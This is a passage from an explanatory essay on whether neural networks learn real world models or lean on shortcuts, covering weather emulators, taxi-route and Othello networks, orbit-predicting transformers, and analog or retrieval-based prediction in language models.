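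The first term penalizes patterns of the wrong strength, and the second penalizes patterns in the wrong place. A network can reduce the second term by making its patterns weaker. Subich and colleagues replaced $\sqrt{P_xP_y}$ with the larger of $P_x$ and $P_y$, so that weakening a pattern below its real strength no longer reduces the term. With a correlation of 0.5 and a real energy of 1, a half-strength forecast now has an error of 1.25, and a full-strength one has an error of 1.

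Subich and colleagues retrained an existing GraphCast with this formula, which took about 26 days of computing on a single processor. The effective resolution of its forecasts improved from 1,250 km to 160 km. Its cyclones became as strong as those in ECMWF's analyses, and their predicted positions were as accurate as before. The two resolution figures reflect different faults, because the original network had too little energy at scales finer than 1,250 km, while at longer lead times the retrained one had too much at scales finer than 160 km. To check that the new detail was not just fixed noise, the researchers grouped forecasts started 12 hours apart into small ensembles. After retraining, these ensembles better represented the range of possible weather.

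Briefly retraining the same network, with the same inputs but a different error formula, corrected much of the blur. That part of the blur is therefore weak evidence that emulators cannot learn dynamics. But matching the energy at each scale is necessary, not sufficient, for realistic weather, and Subich and colleagues say their method does not guarantee physical plausibility.

### Noise in place of blur

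Another way to avoid blur is to train a network to produce an ensemble. The double penalty then loses its force, because some members can put the low at A and others at B. ECMWF trained one ensemble version of AIFS on the continuous ranked probability score. For a single quantity with outcome $y$, this is

$$\text{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are two members drawn at random, and lower is better. In the two-town example, an ensemble with the low at A in half of its members and at B in the rest scores 10, summed over the towns. An ensemble of identical forecasts, whether sharp or blurred, has an expected score of 20.

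A score calculated one place at a time can't detect impossible combinations. Suppose a quarter of the members had lows at both towns, a quarter had none, a quarter had one only at A, and a quarter had one only at B. Each town would still have a low in half of the members, and the ensemble would still score 10.

In *A spectral test of the butterfly effect and physical consistency*, Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2026) looked for physical faults in such ensembles. Using a year of forecasts from 2021, they compared the energy of winds at jet-stream height in ECMWF's physics-based systems and in GenCast, a Google DeepMind emulator that turns random noise step by step into a possible weather state. According to *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, a post about the study, GenCast was realistic at the scale of large weather systems but not below about 400 km. As the forecast went on, energy at the smallest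 scales fell in the physics-based models but rose in GenCast, where the spectrum flattened as it would for random noise.

Kim and colleagues then separated the wind into a rotating part and a part that converges or spreads out. At these smaller scales the two had equal energy in GenCast, which is what random winds would give. Pangu-Weather had the opposite fault, with too little converging and spreading motion. Maps of the jet stream's edges showed sharp filaments in ERA5 and the physics-based forecasts, but a grainy texture in GenCast. The researchers also found the flattened spectrum in several GenCast variants and in AIFS-ENS, ECMWF's ensemble emulator. (Kim and colleagues also report that errors do not grow realistically in GenCast, a separate problem known as the missing butterfly effect.)

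They suspect that the noise fed into the networks survives in the forecasts. That fits their results, but the noise may not be the only source of surplus energy. The retrained GraphCast also has too much energy at small scales, even though it takes in no noise. In either case, training does little to correct the details at these scales, because they contribute little to the total error.

Noise can also upset the balance between wind and pressure. *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (2026) found that an emulator's forecasts of storm Poly departed unrealistically far from geostrophic balance, whereas Pangu-Weather's departed too little. Smoothing the emulator's forecasts brought them closer to those of a physics-based model. Blurred forecasts can therefore score better on a test of balance, just as they can on squared error, so researchers need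 to check the energy spectrum too.

### The impossible street map

The turns in a taxi route can also contradict one another, though in a different way from pressures and winds. Vafa and colleagues built their training routes from the start and end points of real taxi trips, on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each sequence named the start and the destination and then listed the turns as compass directions. A network trained on the shortest routes produced the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

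Even so, none of the networks scored above 0.50 out of 1 on the consistency test, which checks whether a network allows the same continuations after two routes to the same intersection. The researchers generated continuations that were likely under the network after one route, and counted each as allowed after the other only if the network gave every turn in it a probability above 1%. A second test uses routes to different places, where the legal continuations should differ. The network trained on random walks scored almost perfectly on this test, while the ones trained on shortest routes captured fewer than a quarter of the true differences.

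Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that a network's routes implied. They kept the real intersections, followed thousands of generated routes, and added a false street only when a route could not fit the real map. The random-walk network's map had streets labeled northwest that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others. A few random mistakes would not explain this, because when the researchers inserted errors into correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan. They also tested detours by replacing three quarters of this network's turns with the legal turn it rated least likely, and only 51% of its routes remained valid.

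They applied the same idea to large language models using puzzles about three people in three seats. Two sets of clues that leave the same seating arrangements possible should allow the same further clues. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues but scored 0.21 out of 1 on this test, and seven other models scored between 0.08 and 0.53. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

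Later work on the taxi networks separates several possible causes of their inconsistency. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) changed the training objective, as Subich and colleagues did for weather. The networks learned to predict up to eight turns ahead and to keep their internal activity consistent with those predictions. On the shortest-route data, results improved modestly. The consistency score rose from 0.11 to 0.14, and the share of routes that were valid with 1% detours rose from 69% to 73%.

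In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) dispute that the random-walk network's map is incoherent. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the network's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they altered that activity to represent the taxi as next to its destination, the network usually chose the correct turn from the new position. The network stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity. On long trips unlike those in training, the signal for the true position weakens, and the network can mistake the taxi's intersection for another.

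Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, each pair leading to a shared intersection. The network located that intersection correctly after both routes in every pair, yet 94 pairs failed the consistency test. The failures arose later, along the continuations, so a failed test does not necessarily mean that the network had mislocated the intersection. When the researchers moved the destination farther away and left the initial routes unchanged, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. They then strengthened the correct position signal after every turn, which raised the score on the original test from 0.52 to 0.69. The improvement supports their explanation, but a gap remains, so either the repair was incomplete or something else also goes wrong.

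Their defense does not extend to the network trained on shortest routes. By the same measure, they could reliably read only 12.7% of intersections from its activity, and it completed none of its trips in the hardest detour test. The variety of routes in the training data mattered much more than network size, since a smaller network trained on random walks made fewer illegal turns than the large one trained on shortest routes. Both the shortest-route and the random-walk network produce contradictory routes, but the shortest-route network has little of the map, while the random-walk network has nearly all of it and sometimes loses track of its position.

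## Can a network predict orbits without learning gravity?

Planetary motion is relevant to both debates because researchers can train a language-model architecture on a physical system whose law is known exactly. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, which was enough to predict the planets' positions. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also applies to cannonballs and tides. A network that predicts the planets' positions well might have learned Kepler's ellipses, Newton's law, or neither.

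### A rule that works at one distance

Take a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where $GM = 1$ ($G$ is the gravitational constant and $M$ the mass of the star). The planet goes round once every 6.28 units of time. If someone records its horizontal position $x$ every 0.2 units, the values obey the rule

$$x_{t+1} = 1.9601\,x_t - x_{t-1}.$$

The rule is exact apart from rounding in the coefficient, whose exact value is $2\cos 0.2$. It also holds for the vertical position. A network that had learned only this rule would predict every circular orbit of radius 1 perfectly, from any starting point and in either direction.

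At radius 2 gravity is weaker, and a planet needs 17.77 time units to complete an orbit, but the rule still gives 6.28. The rule actually describes a weight on a spring, whose pull grows with distance, so at radius 2 it implies a pull eight times too strong. Data from radius 1 could not reveal the error, because the spring and the star pull equally hard there.

Newton's law leads to a rule that contains the distance $r$. For short time steps it is approximately

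$$x_{t+1} \approx \left(2 - \frac{GM\,\Delta t^2}{r^3}\right)x_t - x_{t-1}.$$

The coefficient is now 1.960 at radius 1 and 1.995 at radius 2, and both are very close to the exact values.

Training on orbits of many sizes would rule out the spring, but a network could still predict orbits without learning gravity. It could use a planet's earlier positions to work out which ellipse the planet is on, and then continue the curve.

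### An accurate orbit network

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found*, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets. They recorded the positions of the planets and the star every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the binned positions as tokens, so the network learned to predict the next position as a language model predicts the next word.

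After training on 20 billion tokens, the network predicted positions in unfamiliar solar systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, meaning that its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny compared with the star's. Every planet therefore followed an exact ellipse, and a network that had learned Newton's law would predict the training data no better than one that had learned only Kepler's laws.

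### The inductive bias probe

Good predictions could not show whether the network had learned gravity, so Vafa and colleagues examined how it learned new tasks. Infinitely many rules fit any small set of examples, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some of these rules over others. If the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should favour rules that depend on the Newtonian state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The probe tests for this preference in four steps.

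1. The researchers made 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples. The input was an orbit, and the target was a number calculated from the state by a simple linear formula, which differed from one dataset to the next.
2. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each dataset, which means that they trained it a little further on the new task.
3. They gave all the copies the same new orbits and measured how much the answers for any two orbits differed.
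4. They compared these differences with those of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as its input.

Let $\hat m_D(x)$ be the answer for orbit $x$ from the copy fine-tuned on dataset $D$. The similarity of two orbits, as the network treats them, is

$$\hat I(x_i, x_j) = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[(\hat m_D(x_i) - \hat m_D(x_j))^2\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_D$ is an average over the datasets. The value is zero if every copy gives the two orbits the same answer, and it falls as the answers diverge. A network that generalised from the Newtonian state would produce about the same similarities as the oracle. This network did not. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

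### Five formulas for gravity

A second test used a quantity that Newton's law defines directly, the force between a planet and its star:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

Vafa and colleagues first fine-tuned the network on the orbits of our solar system, supplying the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions of the force elsewhere on those orbits were poor in both direction and strength. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They gave it two true values from every test system, so it only had to work out how the force changed with distance.

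To see what law the predictions followed, the researchers used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of predictions, and all five were physically meaningless. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and three left out distance. When the researchers gave the true state to a very simple method, which copies the answers of the two most similar training examples, the same search recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

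All five samples came from one fine-tuned network, which computes one function, so the formulas are better read as five bad fits to predictions that follow no simple law. Vafa and colleagues' claim that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample is stronger than the evidence allows. The result still shows that the network's predictions beyond its examples did not follow Newton's law.

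A network trained on pairs of bodies with comparable masses also did badly on the probe, and its forces led to the formula $F \propto m_1/e^{r}$, so the failure was not limited to systems with one heavy star. The researchers also gave three large language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's position at 450 times and the strength of the force at ten of them, without saying that those ten numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the remaining times were poor, although such models are trained partly on physics texts. The trial covered only five solar systems, and newer models have since replaced all three language models.

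### Enough of the board

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to networks trained on the board game Othello. In each small dataset, they assigned every board position a 0 or a 1 at random. They scored separately how well each network treated identical positions alike and told different positions apart. A score of 1 meant perfect performance, and 0 meant an uninformative network.

The transformer's top-ranked move was legal 99.9% of the time. The transformer scored 0.70 on identical boards and 0.62 on different ones. A transformer not trained on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84 after the same fine-tuning, so by this measure training on games did not help.

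The researchers tested five types of network, and all were more likely to confuse two different boards if the same moves were legal on both. The transformer's score for telling boards apart was 0.46 when the legal moves matched and 0.63 when they did not. The researchers also fine-tuned Mamba networks, which have a different design, to reproduce the whole board. The reproduced boards often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks often recover only "enough of" the board to work out which moves are legal.

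Their other results suggest that the networks had learned more about the board than the probe scores imply. The transformer trained on games correctly identified which player had more pieces 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one. The trained transformer's knowledge of the board was therefore incomplete, but it could reuse some of it.

### Did fine-tuning destroy the evidence?

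Fine-tuning changes the network it is supposed to measure. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with a linear probe, which leaves the network unchanged. On 50 sets of orbits unlike those in training, the force the probe read from the network had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. The same probe applied to the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network had done part of the calculation. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05.

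They traced the loss to the deeper layers, where fine-tuning had weakened the network's encoding of speed and distance but not of mass. They blame the fine-tuning data, in which the star always had the same mass. This could explain the failure on our own solar system, which has only one star, but not the failure in the larger test, where the stars' masses varied.

Internò and colleagues weaken the argument that, because the network predicted forces poorly after fine-tuning, it had no information about them before. They do not show that the original network contained Newton's law. The formula they obtained from the network before fine-tuning had an inverse-square term, but also a remainder that depended on distance and mass. Their result concerns what the network encodes, while Vafa and colleagues were measuring what it can reuse. Fine-tuning is a standard way to adapt a trained network to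 new tasks, and knowledge that does not survive it is of little use for that purpose.

A quantity that can be read from a network's activity may also play no part in its predictions. Liao and Cao (2026) tested this in *The Objective Decides* with energy, which stays constant as a planet moves. They could read the energy from the activity of a network trained on orbits, with an $R^2$ of 0.80. They then replaced that part of the activity with the value from another orbit. The resulting change in the network's next-step prediction had almost no correlation with the change in energy (−0.02). This is less surprising for energy than it would be for force, because a planet's position and velocity determine its next position. But the result means that a successful probe for force would need the same kind of check.

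Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) set a standard of this kind for a simpler system, a weight on a spring, in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* They required causal evidence, as well as quantities that could be read from the network, before saying that a transformer used a particular method. They concluded that their transformer used the matrix exponential, a known method that advances the state in time by multiplying it by a matrix.

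### Kepler with a long memory, Newton with a short one

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) accepted that the original network had not learned Newtonian mechanics and tried to find out why by changing three features of the training.

The first change Liu and colleagues made was to replace the bins with continuous coordinates and penalise the network by its squared distance from the right answer. A network that predicts tokens has to learn from data which bins are next to each other. The second change was to add random noise to the input positions during training, which kept long forecasts from drifting into the star or off to infinity.

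With these two changes the network made better forecasts than the best version that used bins, but it still did not compute forces precisely. The third change was to the context length, the number of past positions the network could use. If the star's pull is the same throughout the data, two successive positions are enough to predict the planet's motion with Newton's law, because they give its location and velocity. Liu and colleagues trained networks with different context lengths and used linear probes to look for both the gravitational force and the numbers that describe an ellipse, such as the lengths of its axes.

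| | Context of 2 steps | Context of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Force ($R^2$ of probe) | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Ellipse geometry ($R^2$ of probe) | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| Long forecasts | less accurate | more accurate |

The change from one description to the other was gradual at intermediate lengths. Liu and colleagues explain the last row by how each description handles noise. An ellipse fitted to 100 positions averages out small errors, while a local rule carries any error in its two inputs into the next step. The network that encoded force more precisely was therefore worse at long-range forecasting.

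The result does not apply directly to the solar systems that Vafa and colleagues simulated, because the stars in those systems had different masses. A star's mass can be inferred only from changes in a planet's velocity, which take at least three positions to measure. A network limited to two positions could not have worked out the force in those systems, whatever it had learned about gravity. Liu and colleagues also rely on probes, so their evidence that the short-context network uses the force is indirect.

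*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) later found that the network with the most accurate forecasts was not the one that best learned the direction of the force. The experiment kept the binned positions and added various kinds of physical guidance to a transformer of about the original size. The most accurate forecaster had an extra component that used the distances and relative motion between bodies. Adding this component cut the average squared error from 0.203 to 0.063 (in squared astronomical units), but angular momentum, which a real planet conserves, drifted more in the network's forecasts than it had without the component. A different network did best at learning the direction of the force from 25 labelled points per orbit, although its forecasts of ordinary orbits had more than twice the error. It still scored only 0.54 for direction, where 1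 is perfect and the plain network scored 0.34. The force scores come from a single training run of each network.

### Is an ellipse a world model?

Liu and colleagues call the ellipse-fitting network a "Keplerian world model" but deny that it has learned the mechanism. By the state-map condition, it may have learned everything the data contained. For a single planet orbiting a star of known mass, the ellipse, the direction of travel and the planet's place on the ellipse determine the planet's position and velocity, so they describe the same state. The law of change is also simple in these terms, because the ellipse stays fixed and only the planet's place on it changes. As long as nothing disturbs the planet, Kepler's and Newton's descriptions give identical predictions.

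Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that understanding comes in degrees. A system understands more when its internal model captures real regularities more compactly and predicts reliably in a wider range of conditions. This is a reason to give the network some credit, because an ellipse reduces 100 positions to a few numbers and predicts the next ones, which is much more than memorising them. However, an ellipse predicts reliably in a narrower range of conditions than Newton's law does.

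A disturbance would distinguish the two kinds of network. Suppose the planet at radius 1 suddenly speeds up by 10%. By Newton's law, its orbit becomes a longer ellipse and its period rises from 6.28 to 8.95. A network with the correct two-step rule would follow the new orbit as soon as both of its inputs came from after the change. A network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions would at first use mostly points from the old orbit, so its forecasts should be wrong until those points had dropped out of its context. Liu and colleagues also speculate that a network that has learned the mechanism would cope better with situations outside its training data.

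### An inference about weather emulators

None of these experiments used a weather emulator, so any lesson for weather is an inference. Emulators take in continuous fields instead of tokens, and most receive only one or two recent states, so they cannot fit a curve through 100 past ones. The orbit network came to encode a local law under these conditions. The original orbit network, with its thousands of bins and long context, was more like a language model. This gives some reason to expect that its failure is less relevant to emulators than to networks trained on text.

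A short context rules out shortcuts that need a long history, but it does not show that emulators have learned a local law. Two positions of a planet amount to four numbers, which give a network little to use besides the planet's location and velocity. One of GraphCast's states contains about 235 million numbers. A network could find many regularities in a single weather map, such as the usual course of a storm of a certain shape, and use them to predict the next map.

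The length of the time step also matters. In the worked example, the planet covers about 3% of its orbit between readings, so the change in its motion at each step closely reflects the force on it. A weather system can move and develop considerably in the six hours between an emulator's steps, so the emulator has to learn the combined effect of everything that happens in that time. It could fit that effect without representing the separate forces that produce it.

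The nearest evidence comes from networks that predict fluid flow one step at a time. Internò and colleagues could read a fluid's internal energy from such networks when the networks predicted well, but not when they predicted badly. But in one of the successful cases, the energy was 1.5 times the pressure summed over the whole fluid, and pressure was one of the inputs. Liao and Cao tested a pretrained fluid model with 158 million parameters. They could read the fluid's kinetic energy from the model with an $R^2$ of 0.92, but when they overwrote that value, the model's next prediction hardly changed.

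## Are the models looking up similar past cases?

A network could predict well without learning any law if it had stored enough past cases. Given a new situation, it would find the most similar stored case and predict the outcome that followed it. Meteorologists forecast this way long before they had neural networks, and they have worked out how much past weather the method needs. Some researchers believe language models do something similar with text, and call it approximate retrieval.

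### How analog forecasting works

According to *The prediction of future from the past* (Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues, 2012), forecasters relied largely on their memory of similar weather maps until the First World War. Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist best known for his work on chaos, later turned this idea into an explicit procedure. Suppose an archive holds the states $x_1, \dots, x_M$, recorded at regular intervals, where $x_M$ is the present state.

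1. Choose a measure of the distance between two states, such as the square root of the summed squared differences.
2. Search the archive for the state $x_k$ closest to $x_M$, leaving out the states just before the present.
3. Forecast that the weather $T$ steps from now will be the weather that came $T$ steps after $x_k$, so that $\hat{x}_{M+T} = x_{k+T}$.

The method doesn't require equations of motion, but the past case must closely match the present one. In a chaotic system, a small initial difference $\delta_0$ grows to roughly $\delta_0 e^{\lambda T}$ after time $T$, where $\lambda$ is the rate at which nearby states separate. A forecast based on a poor match therefore starts out wrong and soon gets worse.

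In 1969 Lorenz searched real weather records for pairs of similar states, or analogues, mainly to measure how quickly such states drift apart. *Probability Distributions for Analog-To-Target Distances* describes the data as five years of twice-daily maps of the Northern Hemisphere, showing the heights of three pressure surfaces at about 1,000 points. Lorenz compared maps from similar dates in different years. According to *An Analytic Study of the Predictability*, this gave more than 400,000 pairs, and the difference between even the closest pair was more than half the average difference. Lorenz reported "numerous mediocre analogues but no truly good ones".

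### How large an archive would be needed?

Suppose that two states count as a match if they agree on $d$ independent quantities, and that a randomly chosen past day agrees with today on any one of them with probability $p$. It agrees on all of them with probability $p^d$, so the search takes about

$$\left(\frac{1}{p}\right)^{d}$$

days of weather on average. If $p$ is one in ten, matching two quantities takes 100 days, matching four takes 27 years, and matching ten takes 27 million years.

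Cecconi and colleagues derive a more general version from Kac's lemma, a theorem about how often a system returns to a given region of its possible states. The average time between visits is the recording interval $\Delta t$ divided by the probability of finding the system in that region. If the region contains all states within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the present one, with $\varepsilon$ measured as a fraction of the system's full range, the waiting time is roughly

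$$\tau \sim \Delta t \, \varepsilon^{-D}.$$

Here $D$ is the effective number of degrees of freedom, or independent ways the system can vary. Halving the permitted difference multiplies the wait by $2^D$, which is 8 if $D$ is 3 and about a billion if $D$ is 30.

$D$ can be much smaller than the number of variables. Cecconi and colleagues showed this with a toy atmosphere of variables arranged in a ring. With 21 variables, $D$ was 3.1, and they could find matches within a ten-thousandth of the full range. With 20, $D$ was 6.6, and they found none much closer than a hundredth of the range among 10 million recorded states. Both versions were chaotic, so chaos alone did not explain the difference. The method works for tides because they, too, have few effective degrees of freedom.

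The state of the atmosphere depends on many quantities. In 1994 the meteorologist Huug van den Dool estimated that it would take about $10^{30}$ years to find two weather patterns that matched across the Northern Hemisphere to within the error of the observations. The simple calculation above gives a wait that long for 33 quantities. *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren’t the Key to Predicting the Current Case* (2014), a post on the US government's climate website, cites this estimate and describes a similar difficulty with El Niño, the recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific. Of the six past years with sea surface temperatures most like those of 2014, three led to El Niño conditions the following winter and three did not.

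Emulators have far less than $10^{30}$ years to draw on. *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate* (2024) lists about 40 years of ERA5 as the main training data for AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. Van den Dool's standard may be too strict, because a forecast can be useful without matching the past to within observational error. But Platzer and colleagues show that the distance to the closest match shrinks only as $L^{-1/d}$, where $L$ is the size of the archive and $d$ is the number of effective dimensions. With 30 effective dimensions, going from Lorenz's five years to 40 brings the closest match only about 7% nearer. A forecast copied from that match would start with a much larger error than emulators have after six hours, so emulators can't be copying what followed a single past global map.

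### Small regions and blends

The argument is much weaker for a small region, which has fewer independent quantities to match. In 1989 van den Dool matched only the weather within a circle of about 900 km radius to forecast 12 hours ahead. He usually found several good analogs, and the forecasts were more accurate than assuming the weather would stay the same.

An emulator could use this by matching each region to past cases separately and combining what happened next in each. Even a strong jet stream of 50 m/s carries air only about 1,100 km in six hours, so most of what determines the next state at a given place lies within roughly that distance. GraphCast also applies the same learned rule at every point of its mesh, so it could apply a pattern learned over the North Pacific to the North Atlantic. Forty years of global weather contain many more regional examples than global ones.

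A network could also blend cases. IRI's *CPC Constructed Analogue (CA) Statistical Model* describes a seasonal forecasting method that does this with sea surface temperatures. Because a close natural match is so unlikely, the method builds one by adding past patterns together with suitable weights $a_k$. The forecast then adds together what followed each pattern, with the same weights:

$$x \approx \sum_k a_k x_k \quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat{x}_{\text{next}} = \sum_k a_k F(x_k).$$

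If the true law $F$ were linear, a blend of past states that matched the present exactly would give an exact forecast, even if no single past state came close. The atmosphere's law is not linear, but over a short time it acts almost linearly on small differences between states. A forecaster who blends cases this way is therefore relying on an approximate law, even without writing it down.

Platzer and colleagues note that forecasters now commonly use a few dozen analogs and fit a linear formula to what followed them. This can recover the real system's "local Jacobian", which describes how a small change in each part of the present state alters the next state. *AI-informed model-analogs for understanding subseasonal-to-seasonal jet stream and North American temperature predictability* (2025) adds learned weights for how much each part of a map counts in the search. For summer temperatures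 in Southern California three to four weeks ahead, its forecasts were most skilful with 1,500 to 2,000 analogs.

The difference between retrieval and learned dynamics is a matter of degree here. A fit to nearby cases approximately satisfies the state-map condition, but only near those cases. In practice, the two differ in how quickly their forecasts get worse as the weather becomes less like anything in the archive.

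### Searching the training years for copies

Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, looked directly for copying in two emulators, Aurora and SFNO. They ran each for a year on its own output and compared every state it produced with ERA5 states from 1979 to 2019 that fell within ten days of the same calendar date. They counted a state as memorized if its nearest match was less than half as far away as its second-nearest. The ratio of the two distances stayed close to 1 all year, so they found no sign of memorization. In a second test, they started five rollouts from different random noise, and each produced a different sequence of weather. They conclude that the models show "genuine generalization" and are not "stochastic parrots", the label Bender, Gebru and colleagues applied to language models in 2021.

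The first test is weaker than it looks. Platzer and colleagues give a formula for the average distance to the $k$-th closest match. It implies that the nearest match is on average

$$\frac{d}{d+1}$$

times as far away as the second-nearest. With two dimensions this is 0.67, but with 30 it is 0.97. Almost any weather map that was not a near-copy of an old one would therefore have a ratio close to 1. An even blend of two past maps would also pass, since it is equally far from both. Lehmann and colleagues' result rules out the replay of whole maps, which the size of the archive already made unlikely. It leaves open whether the networks blend maps or assemble them from regional pieces.

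In a related task, adding kilometer-scale detail to coarse weather maps, networks can depend strongly on having similar cases in their training data. *Less is more* (2026) trained networks for this task on between one and eight months of data. Adding a second July to the training data of a network trained on one July reduced its error on January only from 26.7 to 26.6 K. Across 112 combinations of network and test month, the distance between the test climate and the training climate explained 90% of the variation in error, while the amount of training data explained 7%. The error from simple interpolation of the coarse map increased far more slowly with distance.

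We would expect this result from a network that relies on similar cases, but also from any flexible formula fitted to a narrow range of data. A network trained only on July can't have learned how January differs. Experiments on forecasts are more informative. In these, researchers withheld the strongest storms from an emulator's otherwise normal training data.

### Approximate retrieval in language models

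Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, is the best-known advocate of the retrieval view of language models. His paper *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) contrasts language models with databases, which return stored records exactly. A language model reconstructs a likely continuation word by word, so its answer may not match any single document. On this view, a model that appears to have worked out a plan has usually adapted plans from its training data.

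Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether a model has access to meaning. Kambhampati makes a testable claim about how a model produces its answers. His group gave models puzzles about stacking blocks, then replaced the names of the objects and actions with unrelated words. This kept the logic of the puzzles but removed their resemblance to familiar text. GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary puzzles and almost none of the renamed ones.

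Results from later models weakened this evidence. When Kambhampati's group repeated the test in 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview, which was trained on long chains of reasoning, the model solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8% of the renamed ones. The gap shows that familiar wording still helped, but a model that depended entirely on it could not have solved half of the renamed puzzles. The group treated o1 as a new kind of system that may go beyond retrieval.

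Memorized answers have inflated some of language models' test scores. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that GPT-4's training data included solutions to many problems from the programming contest Codeforces, and that GPT-4 did much worse on problems that weren't in the data. They still argue that memorization can't explain everything language models do.

The archive argument also applies to text. If about 20 different tokens could plausibly come next at each point in a passage, there are $20^{10}$, or about 10 trillion, plausible continuations ten tokens long. A large training set has about that many tokens in total, so it can't contain most longer continuations. As with weather, the model can't be looking up the whole continuation, but it could be reusing short pieces.

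Researchers have begun to trace language models' outputs to their training text. OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches the trillions of tokens used to train the institute's OLMo models and highlights any stretch of an answer that appears there word for word. Like Lehmann and colleagues' search, it detects copies but not blends of several examples, and a match does not prove that the matching document caused the answer.

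Ruis, Mozes and colleagues came closer to measuring causes in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They estimated how much individual training documents influenced two models' answers. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. For simple mathematical problems they usually did not, and the same documents tended to influence the answers to many problems of the same type. These documents often showed how to carry out the procedure in formulas or code. The search covered only a sample of the training text, so it could have missed some documents that contained the answers. Even so, the results suggest that the models retrieve facts but generalize methods from worked examples.

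### Many partial rules

A network might hold many narrow rules, each correct in a limited set of cases, that together give the right answer most of the time. Researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", and it falls between a lookup table and a single law.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found such a collection in language models doing simple sums. Individual neurons responded to particular patterns in the numbers, such as an operand within a certain range, and raised the probability of answers that fitted the pattern. For 47 + 38, for example, one rule might favor answers from 80 to 89 and another answers ending in 5. Only 85 satisfies both, though neither rule stores the sum or carries a digit from one column to the next. Nikankin and colleagues found that combinations of such rules explained most of the models' accuracy.

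Othello is a stricter test because its rules are fully known. A lookup table of games would soon run out of matches, because there are about 1.9 billion ways to play the first 12 moves alone. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that Lin and colleagues found earlier in an Othello network. If the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is only a rule of thumb, because it marks D4 as the opponent's even when that square is empty.

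Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. For each neuron they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict how active the neuron would be. In layer 5, trees of at most four questions accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves well when the researchers replaced these rule-like neurons with their trees, layer by layer, but its performance fell sharply when they removed the neurons instead.

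They also disabled the neurons associated with one particular pattern, such as a diagonal line that makes a certain move legal. Outside the center of the board, this cut the move's probability to below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases where that pattern made the move legal, but in only 0.8% of cases where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore do what their rules describe, but the move usually kept some of its probability, so the network must have other ways of recognizing the move. More than half of the layer's neurons did not fit a short rule, and earlier layers appear to build up a representation of the whole board.

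Networks learn Othello gradually, which is consistent with their accumulating a collection of rules, though a network could also learn a single rule this gradually. Yuan and Søgaard trained GPT-2 on different numbers of randomly generated games. It made illegal moves 49% of the time after 2,000 games, 27% after 20,000 and under 0.1% after the full set of several million. When asked for two moves in a row, the seven models in the study made errors 3% to 6% of the time, even after training on the full set. If they were as reliable on the second move as on the first, the rate should have been below 0.2%. Their skill at single moves evidently did not carry over fully to positions they had created themselves.

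A bag of rules can sometimes be equivalent to a law. In Othello, a move is legal if it starts a line that runs across one or more enemy pieces to a friendly piece. Counting every starting square, direction and length gives 960 such patterns. A network that tracked the board correctly and had a rule for each pattern would identify the legal moves exactly, and one layer of the Othello network has more than enough neurons for all 960. But no finite list of special cases covers every state of a continuous system such as the atmosphere. An emulator that worked this way would have to approximate between its rules, and would probably fail outside the range they covered.

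### Proofs that nobody had written

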